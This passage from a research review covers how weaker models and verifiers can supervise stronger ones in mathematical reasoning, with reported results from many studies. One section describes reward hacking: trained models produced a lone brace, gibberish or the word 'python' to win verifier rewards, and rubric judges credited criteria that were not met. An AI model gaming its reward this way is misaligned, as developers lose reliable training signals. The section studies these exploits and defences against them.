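The verifiers above read a solution and output a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to write out a check of each step and then answer "Yes" or "No" when asked if the solution is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks.

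Their jump in difficulty was larger than Sun and colleagues'. The verifier, a small open Google model called Gemma 2 9B, trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It then chose among 32 attempts by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, at each of 500 problems from MATH. The share of problems solved rose from 28% to 44.6%. The generative verifier, which writes out its checks, needed only about five attempts to match what a verifier that outputs just a number achieved with 32.

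On multiple-choice questions in college mathematics, accuracy rose from 47.6% without a verifier to 53.0% with a number-only verifier and 56.1% with the generative one. In abstract algebra, the figures were 37.9%, 50.0% and 53.5%. Each test has only 100 questions, so the two verifiers differ by about three questions on each, and the gain from having any verifier is much better supported than the difference between them.

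The small Gemma verifier learned from example checks that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote with access to a reference solution. Still, the trained verifier worked better than prompting Gemini itself to act as the judge. The method also takes a lot of compute, since checking each of 32 attempts 32 times requires 1,024 written checks for a single problem.

### Training a model against the verifier

Reranking requires many attempts at every question. Reinforcement learning could in principle build the same improvement into the model, so that one attempt is enough. In Sun and colleagues' main result, a 7B model trained this way reached 34.0%, slightly above an earlier model's 33.0%, even though the earlier model had trained on all five levels.

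The breakdown by difficulty is less impressive. The published percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, which gives these counts for the runs that started from MetaMath, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT:

| Training of the 7B model | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 105 | 39 |
| PPO on easy problems, final answers only | 121 | 40 |
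| PPO on all problems, with process reward model | 128 | 42 |
| Iterative DPO on easy problems, with process reward model | 128 | 42 |
| Iterative DPO on all problems, with process reward model | 118 | 28 |

PPO scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model as it goes. Iterative DPO repeatedly collects pairs of better and worse attempts and trains the model towards the better ones. Final answers were available only for the easy problems.

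Reinforcement learning raised the score on easy problems from 44.1% to 53.8% (23 more problems) and on hard ones from 14.9% to 16.0% (3 more). The gain on hard problems is well within chance. Before any reinforcement learning, a 7B model fine-tuned on all levels solved 36 hard problems and one fine-tuned only on easy levels solved 39, a difference too small to show that hard examples are harmful.

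It is also unclear whether scoring hard problems with the verifier helped. Iterative DPO, without using the hard questions, matched the best PPO run. Adding those questions reduced the number of hard problems it solved from 42 to 28. The second PPO run added both the process reward model and the hard questions, so comparing it with the first can't separate their effects. The team also picked the best version of each model using validation problems from all five levels, so some answers to hard problems did influence the results.

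A second set of runs, which started from a weaker model fine-tuned on solutions from a base version of GPT-4, went somewhat better. PPO with the process reward model solved 7 more hard problems than fine-tuning alone (39 instead of 32) and 41 more easy ones. The effect on hard problems may therefore be real, but the evidence for reranking is considerably stronger. The 34.0% mostly reflects a gain on easy problems rather than on problems beyond human supervision.

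### Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone

If the easy problems have known answers, a developer can skip the learned verifier and use RLVR on those problems. This works only if the skill carries over to the hard ones.

Training on easy problems carries over well to hard ones in some settings. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model to solve mazes, using only easy mazes. On ordinary mazes, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 97.0% at the easy level and 57.2% at the hard level. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning fell from 40.1% to 6.0%, so it started much lower and also lost a larger share of its score. As with the graph problems in the first section, training by trial and reward generalised to harder cases better than copying answers did.

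Results on mathematics are mixed. Sun and colleagues ran PPO with final answers alone on their weaker starting model. Training on easy problems raised the number of hard problems solved from 32 to 37, while training on the hard problems, with their correct answers, lowered it to 24. Kordi and colleagues cite work by Pikus and co-authors (2025) in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples worked better than using all the data.

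A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning needs problems the model sometimes solves. GRPO, the most common algorithm for RLVR, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, at least one succeeds 57% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, but only 0.8% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. Hard examples can therefore be the best or the worst training data, depending on whether the model can occasionally solve them.

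*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) uses this idea to train a model on problems that are otherwise too hard for it. It rewrites the problems in easier forms and moves the model towards harder forms as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

The difficulty of the training problems matters less when feedback does not depend on the student solving them. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a teacher model guided a student model throughout the student's own attempts. Final scores after training on grade-school problems were within two points of those after training on very hard ones.

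### How a model learns to fool its verifier

Even if a verifier's error rates stay the same, more of the answers it accepts will be wrong on harder problems, because the model gets fewer of them right. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If half of the model's attempts at an easy problem are right, only about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If just 1% of its attempts at a hard problem are right, about 66% of the accepted answers are wrong.

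In practice, the error rates also rise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a verifier with no access to the correct answers rejected 49% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The share of wrong solutions it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the solutions became stronger.

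Reinforcement learning then exploits the verifier's remaining weaknesses. A verifier learns from the kinds of answers models ordinarily write. If an odd kind of answer happens to score highly, training makes it more common, and the model drifts towards answers unlike any the verifier trained on. The reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation when the emphasis is on how far training has gone.

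In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to judge whether an answer to a mathematics problem matched the known correct one. On a fixed set of answers, the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original model. But after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, the rewards it gave rose sharply while the scores given by GPT-4o, a stronger model, fell. The model being trained had learned to produce a single opening brace or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. This verifier was given the correct answers, and judging hard problems without them is more difficult.

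Random verifier errors do much less damage than systematic ones, as with weak labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a verifier that didn't make this error. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

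A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training. That depends on whether the model can find one of the verifier's errors and reproduce it at will. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied this in a controlled experiment, using tasks in which a program can check both a decision and the reason given for it. The experiment compared that exact check with seven verifiers, each degraded in one specific way, and the models' behaviour in training fell into four patterns. It covered only one kind of task and only models with 4 billion parameters.

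### Hybrid rewards and other defences

An automatic check that compares final answers rarely accepts a wrong one, but it often rejects a right answer in an unexpected form. A reward model rejects fewer right answers but accepts more wrong ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, measured both on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare. One rule-based check accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones.

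The HERO method bases each answer's reward mainly on an automatic check and uses a reward model's scores only for small adjustments. Answers that pass the check get rewards near 1, and answers that fail get rewards near 0. Within each group, the reward model's scores determine the exact reward. With a range of 0.05, failing answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a failing answer can't outrank a passing one. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model being trained can still learn from the small differences in reward.

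Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, then tested it on problems with hard-to-check answers, meaning ones that a program cannot reliably match to the known answer. The model scored 47.1% on these before reinforcement learning. After training, it scored 66.3% with the hybrid reward, 57.1% with the automatic check alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. With a different starting model, the three scores after training were much closer together, at 32.6%, 30.3% and 28.7%. Since all the test problems have known answers, these results are evidence of transfer to awkward answer formats, not to questions that nobody can answer.

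Several other designs use the same principle of limiting what the learned verifier can decide:

- Huang and colleagues consulted a model only when the automatic check had rejected an answer. With a verifier that had no special fine-tuning, this raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%, and they saw no reward hacking.
- *VeriGate* (2026) uses an outcome check to control when a process reward model can influence training. The process model's biases can still get through on problems where the outcome check provides no signal.

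Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer and found that generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning, were far easier to fool than verifiers that give a verdict directly. A misleading phrase in the answer can steer the written reasoning, which a direct verifier doesn't produce. One direct verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. These results are compatible with the success of generative verifiers in reranking, because there the model writing the answers isn't trained against the verifier. A developer might sensibly use a generative verifier to choose among finished answers and a direct one to supply rewards.

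Correct verdicts help, but training may require many of them. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a perfect verifier had to replace the faulty one at every second step to prevent a collapse. Another group in the review retrained its judge on tricks that models had found. This cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run from 655 to 42, but a fresh search found new tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against such exploits during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

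### Tasks without an automatic check

Much of what people want from a model, such as medical advice or good writing, has no final answer that a program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether gains carry over between these open-ended tasks and checkable ones. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. But gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and training with an automatic verifier levelled off regardless of the prompts used.

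Developers who use learned judges for these tasks run into the same exploits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that gave credit for each listed criterion it decided an answer had met. A judge that agreed with a panel of stronger models 92% of the time led to less hacking than one that agreed 76% to 82% of the time. Even with the better judge, some of the credit the models gained during training was for criteria their answers had not met.

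Step-by-step checking is also harder to set up outside mathematics, because experts have to label the steps. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried to do without expert labels on a biology task, predicting how switching off one gene affects another. They combined the verdicts of several AI judges with a test that completes a partial line of reasoning many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. They chose which labels to train on based on whether these sources agreed, both on the step itself and on similar steps. The resulting process reward models were competitive while using fewer labelled steps. However, both the judges and the completion test relied on knowing the final answer, which came from laboratory experiments.

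## Can a weaker model teach a stronger one to reason?

A weak teacher can write a full solution instead of supplying a label or a score, and the strong student can then train on every step. Students trained this way have often solved far more problems than their teachers. In most experiments, though, the training also relied on known correct answers, and the gains were usually smaller without them.

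### Two-stage training without known answers

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues does not work on written solutions. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) looked for a method that does. They used Llama2-70B as the student and tried Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B as teachers. Each teacher trained on correct solutions to half of the training problems in GSM8K or MATH, then wrote its own solutions to the other half. For those problems, the student had only the questions and the teacher's solutions.

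Plain fine-tuning on all of the teacher's solutions did little. With Gemma-2B as the teacher, the student scored 29.0% on GSM8K, compared with the teacher's 25.2%, and 10.0% on MATH, below the teacher's 11.6%.

The first stage of their method tries to keep only the solutions that are likely to be right:

1. Put four of the teacher's solutions in the student's prompt as examples, and have the student solve all the training questions.
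2. Keep the questions on which the student and the teacher reach the same final answer.
3. Fine-tune the student on the solutions to those questions, both the teacher's and its own.

Wrong answers to open-ended questions seldom match, so agreement is a sign that the answer is right. Yang and colleagues ran this stage twice on GSM8K, using the fine-tuned models to produce new solutions.

The second stage also uses the solutions that the first stage discarded. The improved student answers each question ten times. If at least six attempts give the same answer, the method treats that answer as correct and builds a preference pair, which is two solutions to the same question with one marked as better. If the weak teacher also gave that answer, its solution is marked as better and paired with a student attempt that gave a different one. Otherwise, the teacher's solution is marked as worse.

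For example, in one question Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak teacher overlooked the word "twice" and answered 15. The student's attempts mostly gave 25, so the pair contrasts a correct solution with the mistake to avoid. The student then trains on such pairs with DPO or a variant called ORPO.

With Gemma-2B as the teacher, the student scored 56.0% on GSM8K after the first stage and 63.9% after the second with ORPO. The scores were 62.6% and 68.2% with Llama2-7B, and 68.4% and 72.2% with Mistral-7B. The published PGR figures imply that the same student would score about 72% on GSM8K and about 18% on MATH after training on correct solutions. On MATH, ORPO brought the student to between 15% and 17%, while DPO lowered its score with all three teachers. On the two hardest levels of MATH, the student trained with ORPO did better than the one trained on correct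 solutions.

The teacher's solutions helped in the second stage. With Llama2-7B as the teacher and DPO for training, accuracy rose by 3.6 points when Yang and colleagues included those solutions in the pairs, but fell by 0.2 points when they built the pairs only from the student's own attempts.

Most of the improvement on GSM8K, however, did not require any training. Llama2-70B scored between 12% and 18% with no examples in its prompt. With four of Gemma-2B's solutions in the prompt, it scored 56.5%, slightly more than after the first stage of training. Four better-chosen examples raised that to 64.1%, about the same as after both stages. So the student could already do grade-school mathematics, and a few imperfect examples were enough to elicit that ability. Training still has some use, because it is hard to choose good examples without knowing the answers, but a large PGR here mostly measures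 elicitation.

### More solutions for the same money

A small model is cheaper to run than a large one, so a developer can generate more solutions with it for the same money. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024), Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, compared solutions from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B at equal cost to see which model was the better value.

The exchange rate follows from the sizes of the models. A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations to produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If it writes S solutions to each of n questions, and a solution has W tokens on average, then:

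cost = n × S × W × 2P

Setting the two models' costs equal cancels n, W and the 2, which leaves:

weak solutions per question = (strong model's parameters / weak model's parameters) × strong solutions per question

For these two models the ratio is 27/9, so three solutions from the 9B model take as much compute as one from the 27B model. The calculation assumes both models write solutions of similar length, and it ignores differences in hardware.

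Three attempts by a weaker model can be more useful than one by a stronger model. Suppose the strong model solves a problem 40% of the time and the weak model 20%. The chance that at least one of three weak attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. But this helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Bansal and colleagues had the correct final answers, so they could discard every solution that reached a different one.

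They compared the remaining solutions on three measures. The first, coverage, is the share of problems with at least one correct solution. On MATH, it was 11% higher for the 9B model when the budget allowed three solutions per problem from that model or one from the larger model. The second, diversity, is the average number of different correct solutions per problem, and it was 86% higher. At ten times the budget, the 9B model's coverage was 6% higher and its diversity 125% higher.

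The weak model did worse on the third measure. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with wrong reasoning was 7 percentage points higher for the 9B model on MATH and 2 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers judged only 50 solutions from each model by hand, but an automatic check of 500 gave similar results.

On one MATH problem, a model reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. The task was to find the probability that the numbers on three dice multiply to 180. The dice must show 5, 6 and 6, which can fall in three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. The model wrote that the dice must show 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18. It then counted three orders instead of six, so it also got 1/72.

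Despite these flaws, the 9B model's solutions gave better results. At the smaller budget, Gemma2-27B scored 5.8% higher on MATH after training on them than after training on its own solutions. At the larger budget, it scored 4.3% higher. These gains are relative, so a 5.8% gain on a score of 40% would be 2.3 points. On GSM8K the gains were 1.2% and 1.5%. Models trained on the 9B model's data also gave right answers with wrong reasoning no more often than models trained on the 27B model's data, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

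The advantage comes from quantity, and it did not appear in every test. When Bansal and colleagues took one solution per problem from each model, the 9B model's data gave worse results. On Functional MATH, a related test, the 27B model did about equally well with either set of training data. The same was true in a coding experiment at the smaller budget.

The team also compared two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as teachers. At August 2024 prices, 35 solutions from Flash cost as much as one from Pro, and students trained on Flash's solutions did 11% to 32% better. But the students were small Gemma models, so the comparison shows that a cheap teacher can be good value without showing that a weak model can improve a stronger one.

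### What makes a teacher useful

Reasoning models write long, step-by-step solutions, and they usually learn to do so through reinforcement learning. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested whether a student model could learn this from a small teacher with less compute. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models already trained with RLVR on mathematics problems, and the students were larger Qwen2.5 models without that training. Each student trained on one solution per problem from levels 3 to 5 of MATH, using either all of the teacher's solutions or only those with the correct final answer.

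These are the scores on 500 MATH test problems, in percent:

| Student | Weak teacher | Teacher's score | Student before training | Trained on all solutions | Trained on correct solutions | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| 7B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
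| 32B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| 32B | 14B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 82.2 |

The best-known claim from this work is that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. That figure comes from the 7B student with the 1.5B teacher, on this one benchmark, after filtering out the teacher's incorrect solutions. Reinforcement learning improved the student by 20.0 points, and training on the filtered solutions improved it by 18.8. Without the filter, the improvement was 11.0 points, a little over half the gain from reinforcement learning.

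With the 0.5B teacher and no filter, the student's score fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. Yuan and colleagues use a version of PGR whose ceiling is the student trained by reinforcement learning. Like PGR, it does not account for the student's score before training, so this drop counts as recovering 41% of the gap.

The filter hardly matters in the last row of the table, but the 14B teacher there is weaker than its 32B student only in size. After its own reinforcement learning, the teacher scored 20 points higher than the untrained student. The 1.5B teachers are a fairer test because they were both smaller and slightly less accurate than their students.

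The other benchmarks were OlympiadBench, Minerva, a 2023 school competition (AMC) and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The 7B student's average score across all five rose from 30.7% to 45.6% when it trained on all of the 1.5B teacher's solutions, to 50.8% when it trained on only the correct ones, and to 49.3% with reinforcement learning. Part of this gain probably comes from learning to give an answer in the expected form. Before training, the student scored 14.1% on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

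Fine-tuning the 7B student on the correct solutions took about one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning. An anonymous version of *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* also reports that training was 17 times faster for a 14B student with a 7B teacher. An earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, had already trained the teachers with reinforcement learning. A developer who had to train the teacher first would save less time, although one small teacher can teach many students.

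According to Yuan and colleagues, whether a teacher reasons explicitly matters more than its size or accuracy. The 7B student reached 71.2% on MATH with the 1.5B reasoning model as its teacher, but only 67.2% with a 32B teacher that had not been through reinforcement learning. On the AMC problems, the 32B teacher scored 42.5% and the 1.5B teacher 27.5%, but their students scored about 40% and 52.5% respectively. Among teachers without reinforcement learning, size made no meaningful difference. Among reasoning teachers, greater size helped up to a point. For the 32B student, moving from a 1.5B to a 7B teacher added 11.4 points on MATH, but moving from 7B to 32B added only 0.4.

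Training only on the 1.5B teacher's solutions with wrong answers still raised the 7B student's average across the benchmarks from 30.7% to 43.8%. The student can't have learned the right answers to those problems from its teacher, so it probably learned to lay out its work and reason for longer, using mathematics it already knew. The increase in its average answer length from 883 to 1,546 tokens after training on the unfiltered solutions supports this explanation.

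### Learning from failed attempts

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents, which act in an environment over many steps instead of writing one solution. The simulated environments were an online shop (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (AlfWorld). The weak teacher was Llama2-7B, trained on expert demonstrations, and the strong student was Llama2-13B.

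The teacher attempts each task several times, and the environment gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1. Together the attempts form a tree, in which attempts that begin with the same actions in similar situations share a path until their actions differ. If one branch after a split leads to success and another to failure, the choice at the split probably mattered.

Ye and colleagues trained students on these trees in two ways. One turns each informative split into a preference pair and trains with DPO. The other uses Monte Carlo tree search to find the best path, which the student then imitates. The search walks down the tree many times and at each split takes the branch with the highest value of:

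average score + γ × √(log C / c)

Here c is the number of times the search has visited the branch, C is the total number of visits, and γ sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. When the search ends, the method takes the branch with the best average score at every split. The resulting path can combine the opening of one attempt with the ending of another.

| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
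|---|---|---|---|
| 7B weak teacher, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| 13B, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| 13B, expert demonstrations, then pairs from its own attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| 13B, pairs from the weak teacher's tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| 13B, best paths from the weak teacher's tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The numbers are average scores out of 100. Both tree methods beat training on expert demonstrations alone, and the best paths did so by 4.6 to 6.0 points.

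It is less clear how much the student learned from the failures. In a separate test on AlfWorld with Llama3-8B as the student, training on expert demonstrations gave a score of 59.7. Pairing successes and failures at random raised this to 60.4, and pairing them at the splits raised it to 61.9. Imitating the best paths gave 65.7, although that method never deliberately shows the student failed attempts and uses them only to help the search avoid bad branches.

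The weak agent supplied the attempts, but the environment graded them as reliably as the automatic check in RLVR does, so the supervision was not weak in the usual sense. The published results also lack the natural comparison, which is the same tree search over the strong model's own attempts. With simple preference pairs, the weak agent's attempts were slightly more useful than the strong model's own, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Ye and colleagues also warn that the strong model could inherit misalignment from the weak one.

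### How much of the supervision was weak?

Several of these teachers had trained on correct answers or expert demonstrations before teaching. That is consistent with the original experiments of Burns and colleagues, where the teacher's training on ground truth stands in for what a human supervisor already knows. Filtering by the correct answer is harder to defend as weak supervision, because it requires the answers to the problems the student trains on and so can't be done for problems nobody can solve.

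This objection matters more for safety than for capability. Bansal and colleagues also used correct answers to filter the strong model's own solutions, and the weak teacher still produced better results at equal cost. This is good evidence that weak teachers save money, but not that they can replace correct answers.

When Bansal and colleagues stopped using correct answers to filter the solutions, the smaller Gemma model's data lost its advantage. More than 65% of the solutions from either Gemma model were wrong, and the 27B model's data gave slightly better results. Using a language model to judge the solutions cut the share of wrong ones to about 25%, but the 27B model's data remained slightly better. Flash's unfiltered solutions still gave better results than Pro's, perhaps because more than half of Flash's were correct, but two of the three student models did better with five unfiltered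 Flash solutions per problem than with 35.

Yang and colleagues' agreement filter is a possible replacement, since it needs no answers. They compared it with a filter that used the correct ones. The scores below are for Llama2-70B after one round of training on the weak teacher's solutions, in percent:

| Weak teacher and test | No filter | Kept if both models agree | Kept if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
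| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 42.4 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Gemma-2B, GSM8K | 29.0 | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 10.0 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 14.4 | 12.4 | 16.6 |

Filtering by agreement worked nearly as well as knowing the answers on grade-school problems (GSM8K), but it provided little or none of that benefit on competition problems (MATH), where a substitute for known answers would be most valuable. With Llama2-7B as the teacher, 90% of the agreed answers on GSM8K were right, but only 46% of those on MATH. As with a learned verifier, more of what the filter accepts is wrong when right answers are rare. The filter also left fewer than 600 of the 6,000 MATH problems to train on.

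Even a filter that uses the correct answers can select faulty reasoning. In one problem from *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, the task is to find the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten sets, where each set is made from the numbers 1 to 10 and contains the set before it. In a sequence of n sets, each number can enter at any of the n positions or never, so there are (n + 1)¹⁰ sequences of that length. The weak teacher found this formula but made an arithmetic error and answered 0 instead of 5. The trained student answered 5, and Yuan and colleagues present its solution as a correction of the teacher's. But the student used the wrong formula, n¹⁰, which happens to give a total with the same last digit. A filter on final answers would discard the teacher's sound method and keep the student's faulty one.

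The experiment closest to the real oversight problem used OlympicArena, a collection of very hard olympiad questions. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B about 6,000 of these questions without answers, and the teacher, Llama3-8B-Instruct, had no special training on them either. The teacher solved 11.8% of the 313 test problems. The student solved 12.5% (39 problems) after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions and 15.7% (49 problems) after the two-stage method. The improvement is encouraging, but much of a ten-problem difference could be due to chance.

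## What can a weak model pass on besides its answers?

Copying a weak teacher's limits harms a student most when the student is already the better model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-7B to match the token probabilities of a 1.5B model. The 1.5B model scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the training lowered R1-Distill-7B's score from 56.7% to about 50%.

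The small model had scored just 28.5% before reinforcement learning, and its improvement since then was still worth passing on. But its final behaviour mixes that improvement with the limits of a small model. Some newer methods try to transfer only the improvement. Others give the weak model a task in which its limits matter less, such as criticising an answer.

### Transferring a change in probabilities

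Suppose a developer runs reinforcement learning on a small model and compares the probabilities it gives to each possible next token before and after. For each token:

log-ratio = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

The log-ratio is positive for tokens that training made more likely and negative for tokens that it made less likely. To apply the change to a large model, the developer multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by the small model's ratio, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

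new probability ∝ large model's probability × (after / before)^(1/α)

The setting α controls the strength of the change. At α = 1 the large model gets the full change, and higher values weaken it.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. Training moves the small model's probabilities from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.6, which doubles the first and multiplies the second by 0.75. Applying the same factors to a large model that starts at 0.5 and 0.5 gives 1.0 and 0.375, which rescale to about 0.73 and 0.27. Imitation would instead have pulled the large model towards 0.4 and 0.6, making the first token less likely even though training had made it more likely in the small model.

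There is a theoretical reason to expect the log-ratio to be useful. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution to that problem satisfies:

log-ratio = reward / β − a constant for each prompt

Together, the two versions of the small model therefore work like a reward model. In the example, the log-ratios are 0.69 and −0.29, which implies that the first token earned 0.98β more reward than the second. Real training doesn't fully reach the ideal solution, so the log-ratio only approximates the reward.

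### Steering a large model as it writes

The earliest versions did not change the large model's weights. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) combined a small fine-tuned model with a large base model during text generation. The combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy over the small fine-tuned model alone. The method changes the probability of every token, so the models must share a vocabulary.

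*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement by using the log-ratio to choose between passages. The large model writes several short continuations of an answer. The two small models score each partial answer by adding up its log-ratios, and the large model continues from the best ones. Only text passes between the models, so the large model can use a different vocabulary or be available only through a company's interface that hides its probabilities.

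They tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own. The small tuned model, Zephyr-7B, won only about 10% of these comparisons. Its guidance still raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. Using the same scores to choose among complete answers helped less, because that method could not drop a bad answer halfway through. The win rates measure GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method would help on problems with right and wrong answers.

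Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, found that a similar method does help in mathematics. They first took solutions from a 32B model trained by reinforcement learning and checked how often the same model, before that training, would have chosen the same next token. It would have done so more than 95% of the time. The two differed mostly where the trained model checked a step or tried another approach, which suggests that a small model could learn much the same adjustments.

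They then added small models' changes to the untrained 32B model as it wrote. On 500 problems from MATH, the 32B model scored 68.6% on its own, 73.7% with the change from a 1.5B model, 79.0% with a 7B model's and 80.7% with a 14B model's. Training the 32B model directly with reinforcement learning gave 81.3%. The method fell further short of direct training on the harder problems of AIME 2024, where the 14B model's change raised the score from 3.3% to 18.3% and direct training raised it to 27.6%.

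### Direct On-Policy Distillation

Feng and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, trains the change into the large model, which can then work without the small ones. The large model, as the student, writes its own attempts at the training problems. At each position, the method adjusts the student's most likely tokens, raising the probability of those with positive log-ratios and lowering it for those with negative ones. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. Nobody has to check the student's answers at this stage.

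Imitating the 1.5B model had lowered R1-Distill-7B's scores, but this time the same teacher raised them, from 56.7% to 63.1% on AIME 2024 and from 40.5% to 48.8% on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B, which started well above the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6% on AIME 2024. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3% to 58.3%. The scores are averages over many attempts, but each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of five points amounts to one or two problems.

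More training on the log-ratio can make the student worse. The log-ratio becomes unreliable when the student writes text that neither small model would have written. With a limit of 6,000 tokens per attempt, the student's likely tokens were closer to the teacher's than with a limit of 2,000, but its average score was 45.6%, compared with 48.8% at the lower limit.

The log-ratio also hides how the small model got from its first version to its last. A token's log-probability may rise by 0.5 in each half of training, or rise by 2 and then fall by 1, and the total change is the same. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Waypoint-OPD*, keep a checkpoint from halfway through training. Where the two halves pushed in opposite directions, their method ignores the change. They used one 4B teacher for three larger students, with these average scores on seven sets of competition problems, in percent:

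| Student | Before training | Imitation | Direct On-Policy Distillation | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

The teacher scored 56.1% after its own reinforcement learning, about twice as high as any of the students before training. Like Yuan and colleagues' 14B teacher, it was weak only in size, and plain imitation accounts for most of the gains. The smaller gains of R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B are better evidence of weak-to-strong transfer, because those students started ahead of their teacher.

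### Which changes carry over

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, applied many changes to Qwen3-8B, which initially averaged 18.4% on eight sets of competition problems. The change from reinforcement learning on a 4B model added 26.8 points, and the change from supervised fine-tuning added 18.2. The difference between an ordinary 4B model and an ordinary 1.7B one added only 3.4 points, even though the 4B model scored twice as high. A useful change seems to require training on the task, not just a gap in ability.

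The change must also suit the model that receives it. When Wu and colleagues applied the 4B model's change to Qwen2.5-7B, from an older generation, the score fell by 1.7 points on mathematics and 6.4 on code. When they replaced the "before" model in the formula with Qwen2.5-3B, which was not the 4B model's starting point, the mathematics score rose by 6.7 points instead of falling. The distance between the models' probabilities did not predict which transfers would work, so a developer would have to test each pairing.

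### Weak critics

A weak model may notice that an answer overlooks a condition even when it can't solve the problem itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critique only has to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case, even if it doesn't identify the error.

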